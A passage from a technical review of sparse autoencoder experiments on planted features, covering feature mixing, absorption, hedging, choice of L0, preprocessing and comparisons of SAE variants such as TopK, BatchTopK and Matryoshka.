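| Negative | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | The first minus some of the second |

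Correlations of about 0.1 are enough to spoil the latent. (The second feature's overall rate also moves between 5% and 20%, so this isn't quite a one-factor experiment.)

Raising the L1 penalty helps only when the two features are positively correlated. In that case, a latent with a positive component along the second feature also fires weakly when that feature appears alone, and a high penalty on these extra firings outweighs the improvement in reconstruction. The extra firings don't occur in the hierarchy, because the second feature never appears alone, or with negatively correlated features, because the latent's component along the second feature is negative.

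A short calculation shows why the latent leans at all. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1 with firing rates of 0.4 and 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3, and let one linear latent, with a free offset, reconstruct them as well as it can. The best direction is the one along which the data vary most. The variances are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the covariance is 0.3 × √(0.24 × 0.09) ≈ 0.044. The angle θ between the best direction and the first feature satisfies

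tan 2θ = 2 × 0.044 / (0.24 − 0.09) ≈ 0.59

so θ is about 15 degrees. The latent has a cosine of 0.965 with the first feature and 0.26 with the second. The tilt lowers the reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.078. At zero correlation the covariance is zero and the latent doesn't tilt.

The denominator is the difference between the two variances, so the predicted tilt and mixing grow as the features' firing rates get closer. Two equally common features would tilt the latent by 45 degrees at any positive correlation.

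The linear version also leaves out the ReLU. A ReLU latent can match the linear solution only by firing on every input, which a sparsity penalty discourages. A latent that fires only when the first feature is present still tilts by roughly 10 to 12 degrees in this example, and still doesn't tilt at zero correlation. The linear version seems to be a decent guide to the trained SAEs. For the hierarchy in the table, it predicts that the latent's cosine with the second feature is 0.25 times its cosine with the first, and Chanin and colleagues report a ratio of about a quarter.

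With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features perfectly whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even at the low penalty that had allowed mixing. A narrow SAE's latent also matches a single feature when the features are independent. Mixing occurs only when the SAE is narrow and the features are correlated, so an experiment that varied only width on independent data, or only correlation at full width, would not have revealed it.

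SAEs for language models are probably narrow in this sense, and the models' features are probably correlated, so the team looked for the same effect there. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unextended copy, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the movement expected by chance. An old latent that contained part of a missing feature should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, the old latents moved most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. The movement never reached zero, even at 65,536 latents, and it was larger for BatchTopK than for L1 SAEs. The table suggests that this is because BatchTopK lacks the L1 penalty, which suppresses one kind of mixing. That would be an advantage of L1 SAEs, the oldest design, but only for positively correlated features that also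 fire separately.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, isolate this problem with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires with probability 0.4, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They train SAEs with five latents and use BatchTopK because it accepts fractional values of L0.

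At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. At 1.8, the other four latents each picked up a component of the first feature, but none of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, that component was negative. The 1.8 run started from the correct solution and training moved the SAE away from it, so a bad starting point can't explain the result.

The team then changed one factor at a time. When they fixed L0 at 1.8 and varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its size, and disappeared at zero. When they fixed the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and lowered L0 from 2.0 to 1.7, the mixing grew steadily. Below 1.7, a shortfall of 15%, this SAE's latents barely resembled the planted features. When the features overlapped slightly, even an L0 of 1.8 damaged the SAE too much to analyse, so the team used 1.9.

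Their larger test has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing rates that fall from 0.345 to 0.05. They give the true L0 as 11. (The stated rates add up to only 9.9, so the actual ones were probably a little higher.) SAEs with 50 latents gave these results:

| L0 of the SAE | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and the latents for common features suffer most |
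| 11 | The SAE recovers all 50 features |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, others mix features |

SAEs are meant to handle superposition, but this data has none, because its 50 features are perpendicular in a 100-dimensional space. The failure at an L0 of 5 is more striking because the task was so easy. For the same reason, the perfect score at an L0 of 11 is weak evidence of what the right L0 would achieve on data with superposition. In a follow-up that puts the 50 features in 40 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report how similar the latents are to one another, but not how many features the SAEs recovered.

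Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after L0 rises. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong features, while SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 ended up with the correct ones. Starting high is therefore safer when the right L0 is unknown.

The right L0 also depends on width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the cleanest SAEs had an L0 near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even these SAEs mixed in some of the features that had no latent. An L0 that suits the wide SAE is too high for the narrow one, so a comparison that varies width at a fixed L0 also changes how far that L0 is from the right value.

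JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to 11, roughly the true value, as the team varied the weight of its sparsity penalty over a wide range. BatchTopK lacks this advantage because the experimenter fixes its L0. So far, the advantage has been shown only on data without superposition, with JumpReLU SAEs trained using a recipe from Anthropic that differs from the original one.

### Why the correct SAE can lose on reconstruction

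Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand with exactly the planted directions and gave it the same limit of five active latents. Its mean squared error on the 50-feature data was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents mixed features together.

The correct SAE has to leave out about six of the eleven active features on a typical input, and each omission adds nearly the feature's full squared strength to the error. A mixed latent recovers a little of several features at once. In their two-feature example, the first feature fires alone on 40% of inputs, both fire together on another 40%, neither fires on the rest, and only one latent may be active. The correct latents reconstruct the first kind of input perfectly and lose a whole feature on the second, for an average error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4,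 gives an error of 0.31 on the first kind and 0.08 on the second, for an average of 0.15. The mixture has a lower average error because squared error penalises one large mistake more than two small ones. If the second latent may move as well, the merged dictionary described earlier reduces the error to zero.

The comparison on 50 features is slightly unfair to the correct SAE because its offsets were zero, while the trained SAE could learn its own. A good offset can supply the average contribution of the omitted features, but this would lower the correct SAE's error of 4.88 by only about 0.6, leaving most of the gap between the two SAEs.

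The offsets matter more for the accompanying theorem, which states that for a TopK SAE with tied weights and no offsets, the correct solution isn't even a local minimum of the error once some inputs have more than k active features. The proof requires only that features sometimes fire together, whether or not they are correlated, and the slope in it always points towards a positive mixture. That doesn't fit the experiments, in which uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The paper attributes the sign to the correlation, but the slope depends on a product of two positive strengths, which can't be negative. The mismatch more likely comes from the missing offset. In the tilt example, a linear latent without an offset tilts by about 7 degrees even at zero correlation, because it also has to reconstruct the average input. With an offset, only correlation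 causes a tilt.

These results weaken the evidence in most of the variant papers, which plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In this toy data, the trained SAE's curve lay below the correct SAE's at every L0 under 11, so a researcher relying on the plot would have rejected the correct SAE. A lower curve is evidence for a design only if L0 is at or above the true value, and nobody knows the true value for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it at 200 to 250 for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The papers that introduced BatchTopK and Matryoshka reported comparisons on that model at L0 values as low as 16 and 40.

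BatchTopK's lead over TopK may still reflect a real advantage. The toy experiment compares a trained SAE with a hand-built one, not two trained variants, and a design can also reconstruct better for good reasons, such as less shrinkage. But below the true L0, the curve doesn't show whether a design reconstructs better for a good reason or the bad one. Matryoshka's slightly lower explained variance at an L0 of 40 is therefore weak evidence against it.

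Researchers could instead look for the right L0 directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose doing this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, which can be computed without knowing the true features. The average rises when many latents contain a piece of the same common feature, because this makes them more alike. On the 50-feature data, it was lowest at the true L0 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and at about the true L0 when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions. In language models, the average can stay nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are too low.

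### Enough latents, but a hierarchy

With enough latents and the right L0, correlated features did no harm in these experiments. Hierarchical features can still do harm, because an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by merging a parent feature with its child. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested whether trained SAEs do this. They planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one firing on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and trained an L1 SAE with four latents.

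When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one of the rare features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, keeping the child's overall rate at 5% so that only the correlation changed. The child's latent now pointed along a mixture of parent and child, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The other two features were unaffected.

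Absorption was often only partial when the planted data were less regular. When the parent's strength varied slightly from input to input, its latent often still fired on inputs that contained the child, but weakly. It output 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had strength 1, and nothing when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent output 0.67 when both were present. The earlier post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also reports that with imperfect co-occurrence, absorption depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

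Partial absorption is easy to overlook because F1 scores a parent latent the same whether it outputs 0.22 or 1. The absorption does show up in the cosine of the child's latent.

The paper also reports absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. This test had twelve features and k = 2. The parent fired with probability 0.4, the child with probability 0.6 whenever the parent did, and the other ten with probability 0.15 each. The true L0 was therefore 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14, so k was about 7% too low. This shortfall is smaller than the one in the five-feature experiment, but that experiment suggests it may matter. The result shows that BatchTopK can absorb when k is slightly too low, but not what happens when k matches the true L0, where merging features would do much less to reduce the loss.

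One early remedy for absorption was to tie the encoder weights to the decoder weights. Absorption needs the two to differ, because the parent's latent keeps the parent's direction in its decoder while its encoder subtracts the child's direction so that the latent does not fire when the child is present. Tying the weights prevents this, and it seemed to solve the problem in toy data with one latent per feature. But the follow-up post *Broken Latents* found that tied SAEs fail when that one factor changes and there are fewer latents than features.

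### Whether Matryoshka trades absorption for hedging

Bussmann and colleagues found almost no absorption in the tree-structured test described earlier. *Feature Hedging* argues, however, that the first group of a Matryoshka SAE's latents is in effect a very narrow SAE, so a parent's latent there should point partly towards its children's features.

The tree test couldn't settle this. Its plots show small leftover overlaps between the Matryoshka latents and the wrong features, but Bussmann and colleagues didn't investigate whether hedging caused them. They also drew the sizes of the SAE's nested groups at random for each batch, so no latent belonged permanently to one narrow group.

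Chanin and colleagues varied β, the weight on the inner group's loss in a Matryoshka SAE. Their toy data has a parent feature that fires on 25% of inputs and three child features that each fire on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The SAE has four latents, with only the first in the inner group. Setting β to 0 gives a standard SAE, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary Matryoshka loss. They started every run from the correct solution and observed which solution training reached.

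At β = 0, the parent latent's encoder gained negative components of the children, which is absorption. When the inner loss alone determined the first latent, which is equivalent to an infinite β, the encoder gained positive components, which is hedging. Because the two errors have opposite signs, an intermediate β should cancel them, and at β = 0.25 the SAE was nearly perfect. Less absorption therefore comes with more hedging, at least in this data.

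Hedging does less damage than absorption here, though. A rough calculation for this generator gives a fully hedged parent latent a cosine of about 0.96 with the parent and 0.16 with each child. It fires exactly when the parent does, so its F1 is 1. With complete absorption, the parent's latent points exactly along the parent but doesn't fire when any child is present, which is 39% of the time. Its F1 falls to 0.76, and each child's latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with its feature. Accepting hedging to reduce absorption, as Matryoshka does, is therefore a good trade here on either measure. The trade gets worse as children become more common, as in the earlier example where the cosine was 0.85.

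No single β can balance hedging and absorption for all the children when their frequencies differ, either. When the three children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, even the best β, about 0.17, left the parent's latent hedging the most common child and absorbing the rarest. The team suggests learning a separate weight for each latent but leaves this to future work.

They tested the simpler fix, which they call a balance Matryoshka SAE, on Gemma 2 2B. It had 32,768 latents in five nested groups, with each group's loss weighted at a fixed fraction of the next larger group's. They trained ten SAEs for each fraction. A fraction of about 0.75 beat both the standard SAE and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including how well a single latent predicts a label and how well researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. Absorption stayed low. But higher fractions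 did better on a related test, which removes a misleading concept from a classifier, and the team couldn't explain why.

Bussmann and colleagues had already tried giving the small groups less weight and decided against it. They weighted each group by the number of latents it adds, which improved the language model's predictions but made absorption worse. The two results are compatible because their weighting was much steeper. With their usual five groups, the smallest would get about 6% of the largest group's weight, compared with 32% at a fraction of 0.75.

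The sweep that favoured 0.75 used k = 40, but *Sparse but Wrong* later estimated a correct L0 of 200 to 250 for the same layer. If that estimate is right, every SAE in the sweep was mixing features because too few latents could fire, and the best fraction at a suitable L0 could be quite different.

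## Grids that vary several factors together

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together, like the mixing that appeared only when an SAE was narrow and the features were correlated. A grid can catch these faults because it includes SAEs trained on every combination of several settings. But enough training for one combination may be far too little for another.

### 256 features in 64 dimensions

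Problem O43 of the MAIS agenda specifies a grid, fixing the generator, the SAE, the optimiser and the definition of success in advance. The generator plants 256 features as random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature fires with a strength between 1 and 2 on one input in 32, so the true L0 is 8. The generator also sorts the features into 128 pairs and makes a fraction γ of the pairs nested, meaning the child fires only when its parent does. Eleven values of γ, five L1 penalties λ and three widths (128, 256 and 512 latents) give 165 cells, with 20 SAEs in each.

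The grid was meant to show where recovery gives way to merging, which is the cheapest solution for a single parent and child. Plascencia found neither. The first 200 SAEs covered ten cells and followed the protocol exactly, computing every update from all 262,144 training inputs. Another 3,300 covered the whole grid with ordinary small batches. No SAE in either set recovered all 256 features, and none contained a merged latent. (A third of the 3,300 had only 128 latents and could not have recovered everything.)

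Few features were recovered even individually. Across the ten cells, the average share of features that had their own latent at a cosine of 0.95 or more ranged from 0 to 0.036. The best cell in the full grid reached 0.046, or about 12 features.

This table shows the ten cells, with Plascencia's densities converted into numbers of active latents. A feature's best cosine is its cosine with the nearest latent.

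| Nesting γ | Penalty λ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features above 0.90 | L0 of the SAE | True L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.59 | 0 | 123 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.51 | 10 | 75 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15 | 78 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 | 6.1 |
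| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.54 | 0 | 120 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34 | 120 | 6.1 |

The latents aligned better than chance, since the nearest of 256 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.34. Reconstructions explained well over 99% of the variance in every cell. Plascencia calls this combination of good reconstruction, poor alignment and dense codes the diffuse phase.

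The L0 column explains much of it. Every SAE used more active latents than the data has dimensions, and 64 independent directions with free weights can build any vector in 64 dimensions. Plascencia reports densities 10 to 28 times the true value. The lowest ratio is for the SAE with 512 latents, and it compares the fraction of latents that are active with the fraction of features that are active. By number of active units, that SAE was about 20 times too dense. The count includes any activation above 10⁻⁸, so part of the excess may be very small activations.

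Of the five penalties, 0.003 gave the best alignment. Plascencia notes that the decline at 0.01 is consistent with L1 shrinkage, but the measurements do not isolate a cause. Doubling the width at λ = 0.001 raised the matched share from 0.001 to 0.036 and the median cosine from 0.57 to 0.71. Plascencia calls width the strongest lever, which is true of the matched share, but the median cosine varied more with the penalty. Across the ten cells, only the wider SAEs split a feature between two latents, in 5 of 20 runs.

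### How far the null result reaches

The thresholds are strict, but a looser recovery threshold would not change the overall result. At the best penalty, only about one feature per SAE had its own latent at a cosine of 0.95, and only 23 features (9%) had a latent above 0.90. The test for merging is much stricter than the test for recovery. A latent counts as merged only if it lies within a distance of 0.05 of a positive combination of two features, whereas a cosine of 0.95 allows a distance of 0.32 from a single feature. The absence of merges is weaker evidence than the absence of recovery, because a latent pointing roughly between parent and child, with a little of many other features mixed in, would fail both tests.

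A more serious limit is that all the penalties were light and no cell had an L0 near the true value. This loss shrinks features by λ, so even the heaviest penalty would take at most 1% off a feature of strength 1 or more. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tried heavier penalties on a smaller problem, in which a toy network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. L1 SAEs recovered 15% of those 22 at the lightest penalty, with an L0 of 15, and 77% at the heaviest, with an L0 of 4. After adjusting for the different loss formulas, Bal's heaviest penalty was five times the MAIS maximum, and it acted on weaker features. The decline between λ = 0.003 and 0.01 is a reason to doubt that heavier penalties would help the MAIS SAEs, but the grid doesn't include penalties heavy enough to tell.

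The protocol also uses only a plain L1 SAE, with no method for reviving dead latents, so the grid doesn't directly test TopK or Matryoshka SAEs. But Korznikov and colleagues found low recovery in designs other than L1 with both width and L0 set to the true values, although their data was harder by the compressed-sensing measure.

### Why nesting appeared not to matter

The grid was built to study nesting, which had almost no measurable effect. At λ = 0.01, the median cosine was about the same for every γ up to 0.5, then fell to 0.47 when every pair was nested. In the full grid, the best cell without nesting matched 4.6% of features and the best cell with complete nesting matched 4.5%. But these SAEs recovered so little that nesting could not have reduced recovery much. The four cells with γ other than 0.5 also all used λ = 0.01, a penalty at which hardly any latent came close to a feature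 even without nesting.

Moving γ from 0 to 1 also changes three things at once. A nested child fires only when its own switch and its parent's are both on, which happens on one input in 1,024. The nesting therefore adds dependence, makes half of the features 32 times rarer, and cuts the true L0 from 8 to about 4. The rarer features should be harder to learn, but the lower L0 should make the whole problem easier, so a net effect near zero could be the sum of several real effects that offset each other.

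In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct the child's probability by dividing it by its parent's. Here both probabilities are 1/32, so the corrected child would fire every time its parent did, and the pair would no longer be a hierarchy. A better control would keep all the features independent and make half of them fire on one input in 1,024. The firing rates and the true L0 would then match those of the fully nested dataset, so any difference between the two datasets would come from dependence alone. Plascencia lists a matched-frequency control among the next steps.

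### When changing the coordinates reverses the result

The MAIS grid trains every SAE on data in the generator's original coordinates. Researchers often rescale activations before training an SAE. An experiment with planted features can test whether this helps, but the result depends on where the experimenter planted the features.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, study the last step of a network, where a linear layer called the readout turns an activation vector into scores for the possible outputs. The readout stretches some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error along the second, so an SAE trained on the scores will concentrate on the first. Their preprocessing, RC-DS, divides out this scaling.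 The original and rescaled data can be converted exactly into each other, so a difference in information can't explain a difference in recovery.

Their test has 16 random features in 8 dimensions, with two active per input, and uses TopK SAEs. With s for the sparse sum of planted features and R for the matrix of gains, whose largest entry is 100 times its smallest, the output scores are Rᵍs. The SAE trains on these scores after preprocessing has removed a power t of the gains, so it receives

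Rᵍ⁻ᵗ s

With g = 1, the features exist before the readout stretches them. With g = 0, they are planted directly in the output scores. Recovery is the average cosine after one-to-one matching, as in the MCC but keeping the sign:

| Where the features were planted | SAE trained on output scores (t = 0) | SAE trained on RC-DS (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the readout (g = 1) | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| In the output scores (g = 0) | 0.836 | 0.482 |

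The two scores of 0.836 are equal by construction, because in both cases the gains cancel and the SAE receives identical inputs. The experiment measures the loss from a mismatch, which is nearly total. Sixteen random directions in 8 dimensions would score roughly 0.5 on this measure.

Recovery falls steadily as the distortion grows. In a separate run with more data and training, and with features planted before the readout, SAEs trained on the scores reached a recovery of 0.91 with equal gains, 0.74 with a tenfold range of gains and 0.51 with a hundredfold range. Correcting only the loss, by measuring the SAE's errors in the unstretched space while still giving it the stretched inputs, raised recovery from 0.48 to 0.63, compared with 0.82 for RC-DS. The remaining gap is related to the inputs the encoder receives.

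Xiao and Wilson then varied other factors in a grid of 288 SAEs, crossing two levels of similarity between the feature directions with one, two or four active features, two learning rates, two ranges of gains and four kinds of preprocessing, with three seeds each. (They call the first factor correlation, but it refers to the angle between features, not to how often they fire together.) With equal gains, RC-DS and the output scores gave the same recovery. With a hundredfold range, RC-DS was ahead in 10 of the 12 combinations of similarity, activity and learning rate. The advantage was therefore not universal, even though all of these features were planted before the readout, which favours RC-DS. Planting the features in the output scores instead reverses the advantage.

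This weakens the case for any preprocessing method that has performed best on planted data. Experimenters usually generate features of equal length, spread evenly in all directions, and train on the raw data. Rescaling such data can easily look harmful, but if they stretch the data first, a method that undoes the stretching will look excellent, so either result depends on the experimenters' choice. The same caution applies in principle to rankings of SAE designs measured in a single coordinate system, though Xiao and Wilson tested only TopK.

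One option is to infer the better coordinates from the data. Xiao and Wilson fitted a formula that uses the overlap between inputs, the spread of their variances and the chosen k, but not the planted features. They froze it before training another 288 SAEs. It correctly predicted whether RC-DS or the output scores would give the higher F1 in all 36 comparisons, including two with the same gains but differences of +0.41 and −0.45. These comparisons used the same family of generators as the data used to fit the formula. Their forecast of how well latents would detect labels in language models was worse than predicting no difference.

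ZCA whitening, a standard method, also did better than RC-DS in 34 of the 36 comparisons. It rescales the data until all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and it doesn't use the readout. When planted features are evenly spread, their sum already has roughly equal variance in every direction, so whitening would undo most of the stretching wherever the stretching was applied. This can't fully explain the result, because whitening also did better in nearly every comparison in which RC-DS had already removed the distortion exactly.

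### Too little training can look like an effect of sparsity

Some differences between coordinates arise because an SAE learns faster in one than in another. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the scores that Qwen2.5, a small language model, gave to six emotion labels. RC-DS led in explained variance by 0.0198 after 60 passes through the data, but by only 0.0016 after 1,000. In a grid, if learning speed varies with one of the factors, undertraining can be mistaken for an effect of that factor.

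Bal found a clear case while reproducing the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bal varied the number of features and the probability that each feature is zero, and measured how far a feature has a dimension to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction the network assigns to feature i. The value is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1/2 for a pair pointing in opposite directions. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, so the right answer is 1 at any sparsity. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8% of features appeared to share dimensions when each was zero 95% of the time, and about 82% did when each was zero 99% of the time. After 8,000 steps, all the sharing had disappeared.

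Too few examples of rare features caused the error. A feature present in 1% of inputs gets a hundredth of the training signal of one that is always present, so after the same number of steps it is much further from its final direction. The result would have seemed normal in the cells with more features than dimensions, because the theory predicts more superposition in sparser data. Bal noticed the error only because the grid included a column where superposition was unnecessary.

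This happened in the network that produces the activations, before any SAE was involved. It matters for SAE experiments that take their planted directions from such a network, as Cui and colleagues did, because a half-trained network supplies the wrong directions. The same mechanism can affect an SAE directly, since a latent for a rare feature learns only from inputs that contain that feature.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, aimed for 60 active per input, and varied how unequal the firing rates were. With equal rates, the average matched cosine of L1 SAEs fell from 0.98 with the fewest features to 0.37 with the most. Which design scored higher also depended on the planted features. L1 beat TopK by 0.78 to 0.23 on 9,216 features with equal rates, but TopK beat L1 by 0.76 to 0.33 on 3,072 features with the most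 unequal rates.

Both factors in this grid, the number of features and how unequal their rates are, also change how many examples each feature gets. Every SAE made five passes through one million inputs, about 39,000 steps. The true L0 stayed near 60, so adding features made each one rarer. With equal rates, a feature appears about 19,500 times in the million inputs when there are 3,072 features, but only about 4,900 times when there are 12,288. In the most unequal setting with 12,288 features, the rarest appears about 490 times. The most unequal setting also lowers the true L0 to about 50, because the formula would give the most common features probabilities above 1 and the generator caps them.

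Choi and colleagues chose five passes to make insufficient training less likely. Their own method, which computes the code for each input by iterative optimisation, recovered almost everything in all 16 settings, so the million inputs contained enough information. The other SAEs may still not have finished learning from them. Longer runs in the settings where they failed would help show whether those designs learn slowly or settle on the wrong answer.

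Plascencia ran this check at the best cell of the MAIS grid. Doubling the training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729 and left the number of features above 0.90 at about 23. With small batches, the SAEs reached about the same level after 60,000 steps and stayed there for the remaining 140,000. Rarity also can't explain the failure at γ = 0, because every feature there fires on one input in 32. Training therefore seems to settle in the diffuse phase, at least under these penalties.

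A flat loss curve would have been weaker evidence. In a separate audit of 48 SAEs trained on Qwen2.5, Xiao and Wilson checked whether four training recipes produced a stable loss and an accurate fit. Under one recipe, which lowered the learning rate over time and copied the decoder's weights into the encoder, 10 of 12 SAEs had a stable loss but only 3 were accurate. A small enough learning rate makes almost any loss look stable. In an experiment with planted features, it is safer to extend the training and track feature recovery directly.

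Bal's control can be used for SAEs with some care. At each level of sparsity, the experimenter can add a cell with independent, perpendicular features, enough latents and the right L0, where a trained SAE should recover every feature. If it doesn't, the first thing to suspect is the training. It also helps to base the training length on how often the rarest feature appears, and to report recovery separately for rare and common features. Separate reporting would have helped in Plascencia's longer run, where a quarter of the features fire on only one input in 1,024, or about 256 times in the whole training set. Their latents could have improved a good deal without moving the median or reaching a cosine of 0.90.

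## Several variants trained on the same planted data

A paper that introduces an SAE variant usually compares it with one older design, on planted data containing the fault the new design targets. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained two TopK SAEs together and penalised differences between their decoder directions, on the theory that a feature both SAEs find is more likely to be real. They also restarted any SAE in which too many latents stayed inactive early in training.

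Their data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, split into 12 groups so that features in the same group would fire together. Each SAE had 512 latents and a k of 36, the stated true L0. With both changes, the SAEs recovered more planted features than plain TopK. The theory held up only partly. Latents that the two SAEs shared tended to match a planted feature (correlation 0.63), but each plain SAE also had about 5 to 15 latents that closely resembled a latent in the other SAE and no planted feature. The restarts removed most of these, and adding the penalty to the restarts changed the reconstruction error by only 2.4%.

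It's unclear how correlated the features were. The written procedure activates one group per input and three features within it, which gives a true L0 of 3. An L0 of 36 requires three features from every group, which would make two features from the same group slightly less likely than chance to fire together. The team also didn't vary the grouping, so we can't tell from this test whether the benefit depends on it.

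Two studies from 2026 instead train several variants on the same data at the same L0. In the first, TopK far outperforms the other variants, all of which fail, including Matryoshka. In the second, which doesn't include TopK, Matryoshka performs best.

### Independent features, with the right width and L0

Korznikov and colleagues removed most of the difficulties studied in the small experiments. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made the features fire independently, and gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the planted data. The remaining difficulty was that the directions overlapped, about two and a half times as much as in SynthSAEBench.

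In one dataset, every feature fires on one input in 160. In the other, the firing rates range from one in 16 to about one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the true L0 is still 20. This table shows the share of planted features that have a cosine of at least 0.8 with some latent. (The nearest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.35.)

| Variant | Equal firing rates | Unequal firing rates |
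|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7–9% |

At equal rates, the three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance. At unequal rates, all four designs explained about 71%, even though TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

The two columns may have the same explanation, which is that each design finds features down to some firing rate and misses rarer ones. Korznikov and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in the second dataset. If so, given how they drew the rates, a recovery of 43% implies a cutoff near one input in 1,100 for TopK, and a recovery of 8% implies a cutoff near one in 35 for the others. The single rate in the first dataset, one in 160, lies between these cutoffs, so TopK should find everything there and the others nothing.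 The gap of nearly 100 points may therefore be a poor measure of how much the designs differ in general, because a somewhat higher or lower rate could have produced a much smaller gap.

Counting every feature equally also makes the results on unequal firing rates look worse than they are. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK missed only the rarest features, those contribute about 0.3 of the 20 features active on an average input. The other three designs missed features that account for almost half of all firings.

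The description of these runs doesn't give the number of training inputs, which matters because the rarest feature would need about 316 million inputs to appear 1,000 times. Rarity can't explain the failures when all features are equally common, since a million inputs then contain over 6,000 examples of each, but the SAEs could still have stopped learning too early. There are also no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary with initialisation.

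Korznikov and colleagues treated TopK differently in different versions of their paper. An earlier main text covered only BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They left TopK and Matryoshka to an appendix, where they called TopK's success an artifact of the simplified setting. In the abstract published with ICML 2026, they instead say that three of four designs fail. The argument in the appendix was weak. Their evidence was that, on a language model, a TopK SAE with partly random weights scored about as well as a fully trained one. That result is a reason to distrust the tests used on language models, which don't measure recovery, but it doesn't show whether TopK also finds better directions there.

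### Whether a fixed limit explains TopK's lead

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves training less room to find other representations of the data. TopK and BatchTopK differ mainly in whether the limit applies to each input or to the batch average. If all other training settings were the same, the limit must somehow cause the gap.

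A check on language models supports part of this explanation. The post *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* reports that an SAE trained with one of the two selection rules didn't work when the other was swapped in after training. The rule therefore affects what the SAE learns as well as which latents it selects.

The number of active features varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so TopK's fixed limit of 20 is wrong for most inputs. BatchTopK can adapt to this variation and should have had the advantage. Any benefit of the fixed limit must therefore come from its effect on training rather than from a better fit to the data.

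In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered nearly as many features as TopK, but on data that was much easier by the compressed-sensing measure. BatchTopK's flexible limit may hurt only when overlap makes it hard to tell which features are active.

Two further experiments could separate the possible causes. One is to start a BatchTopK SAE at the planted directions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did in their toy data, and check whether training moves it away. If it stays, the correct solution is stable and the problem is that training doesn't reach it. The other is to apply the BatchTopK limit to small groups of inputs and vary the group size. A group of one gives TopK, and larger groups let the number of active latents vary more between inputs, so the experiment would show how much variation makes recovery fail.

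The failures of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka are also not independent, because BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly the same design after training, and the Matryoshka SAE in this test was a BatchTopK SAE with nested losses. Because BatchTopK failed, the test could hardly measure what the nested losses add.

### Five variants on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted data with more of the structure that language models probably have. The standard SynthSAEBench generator has 16,384 features with unequal firing rates, and it arranges some of them in 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and every feature above the bottom level has four children, so the trees hold 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features. The other 5,504 are outside the trees. Siblings never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does.

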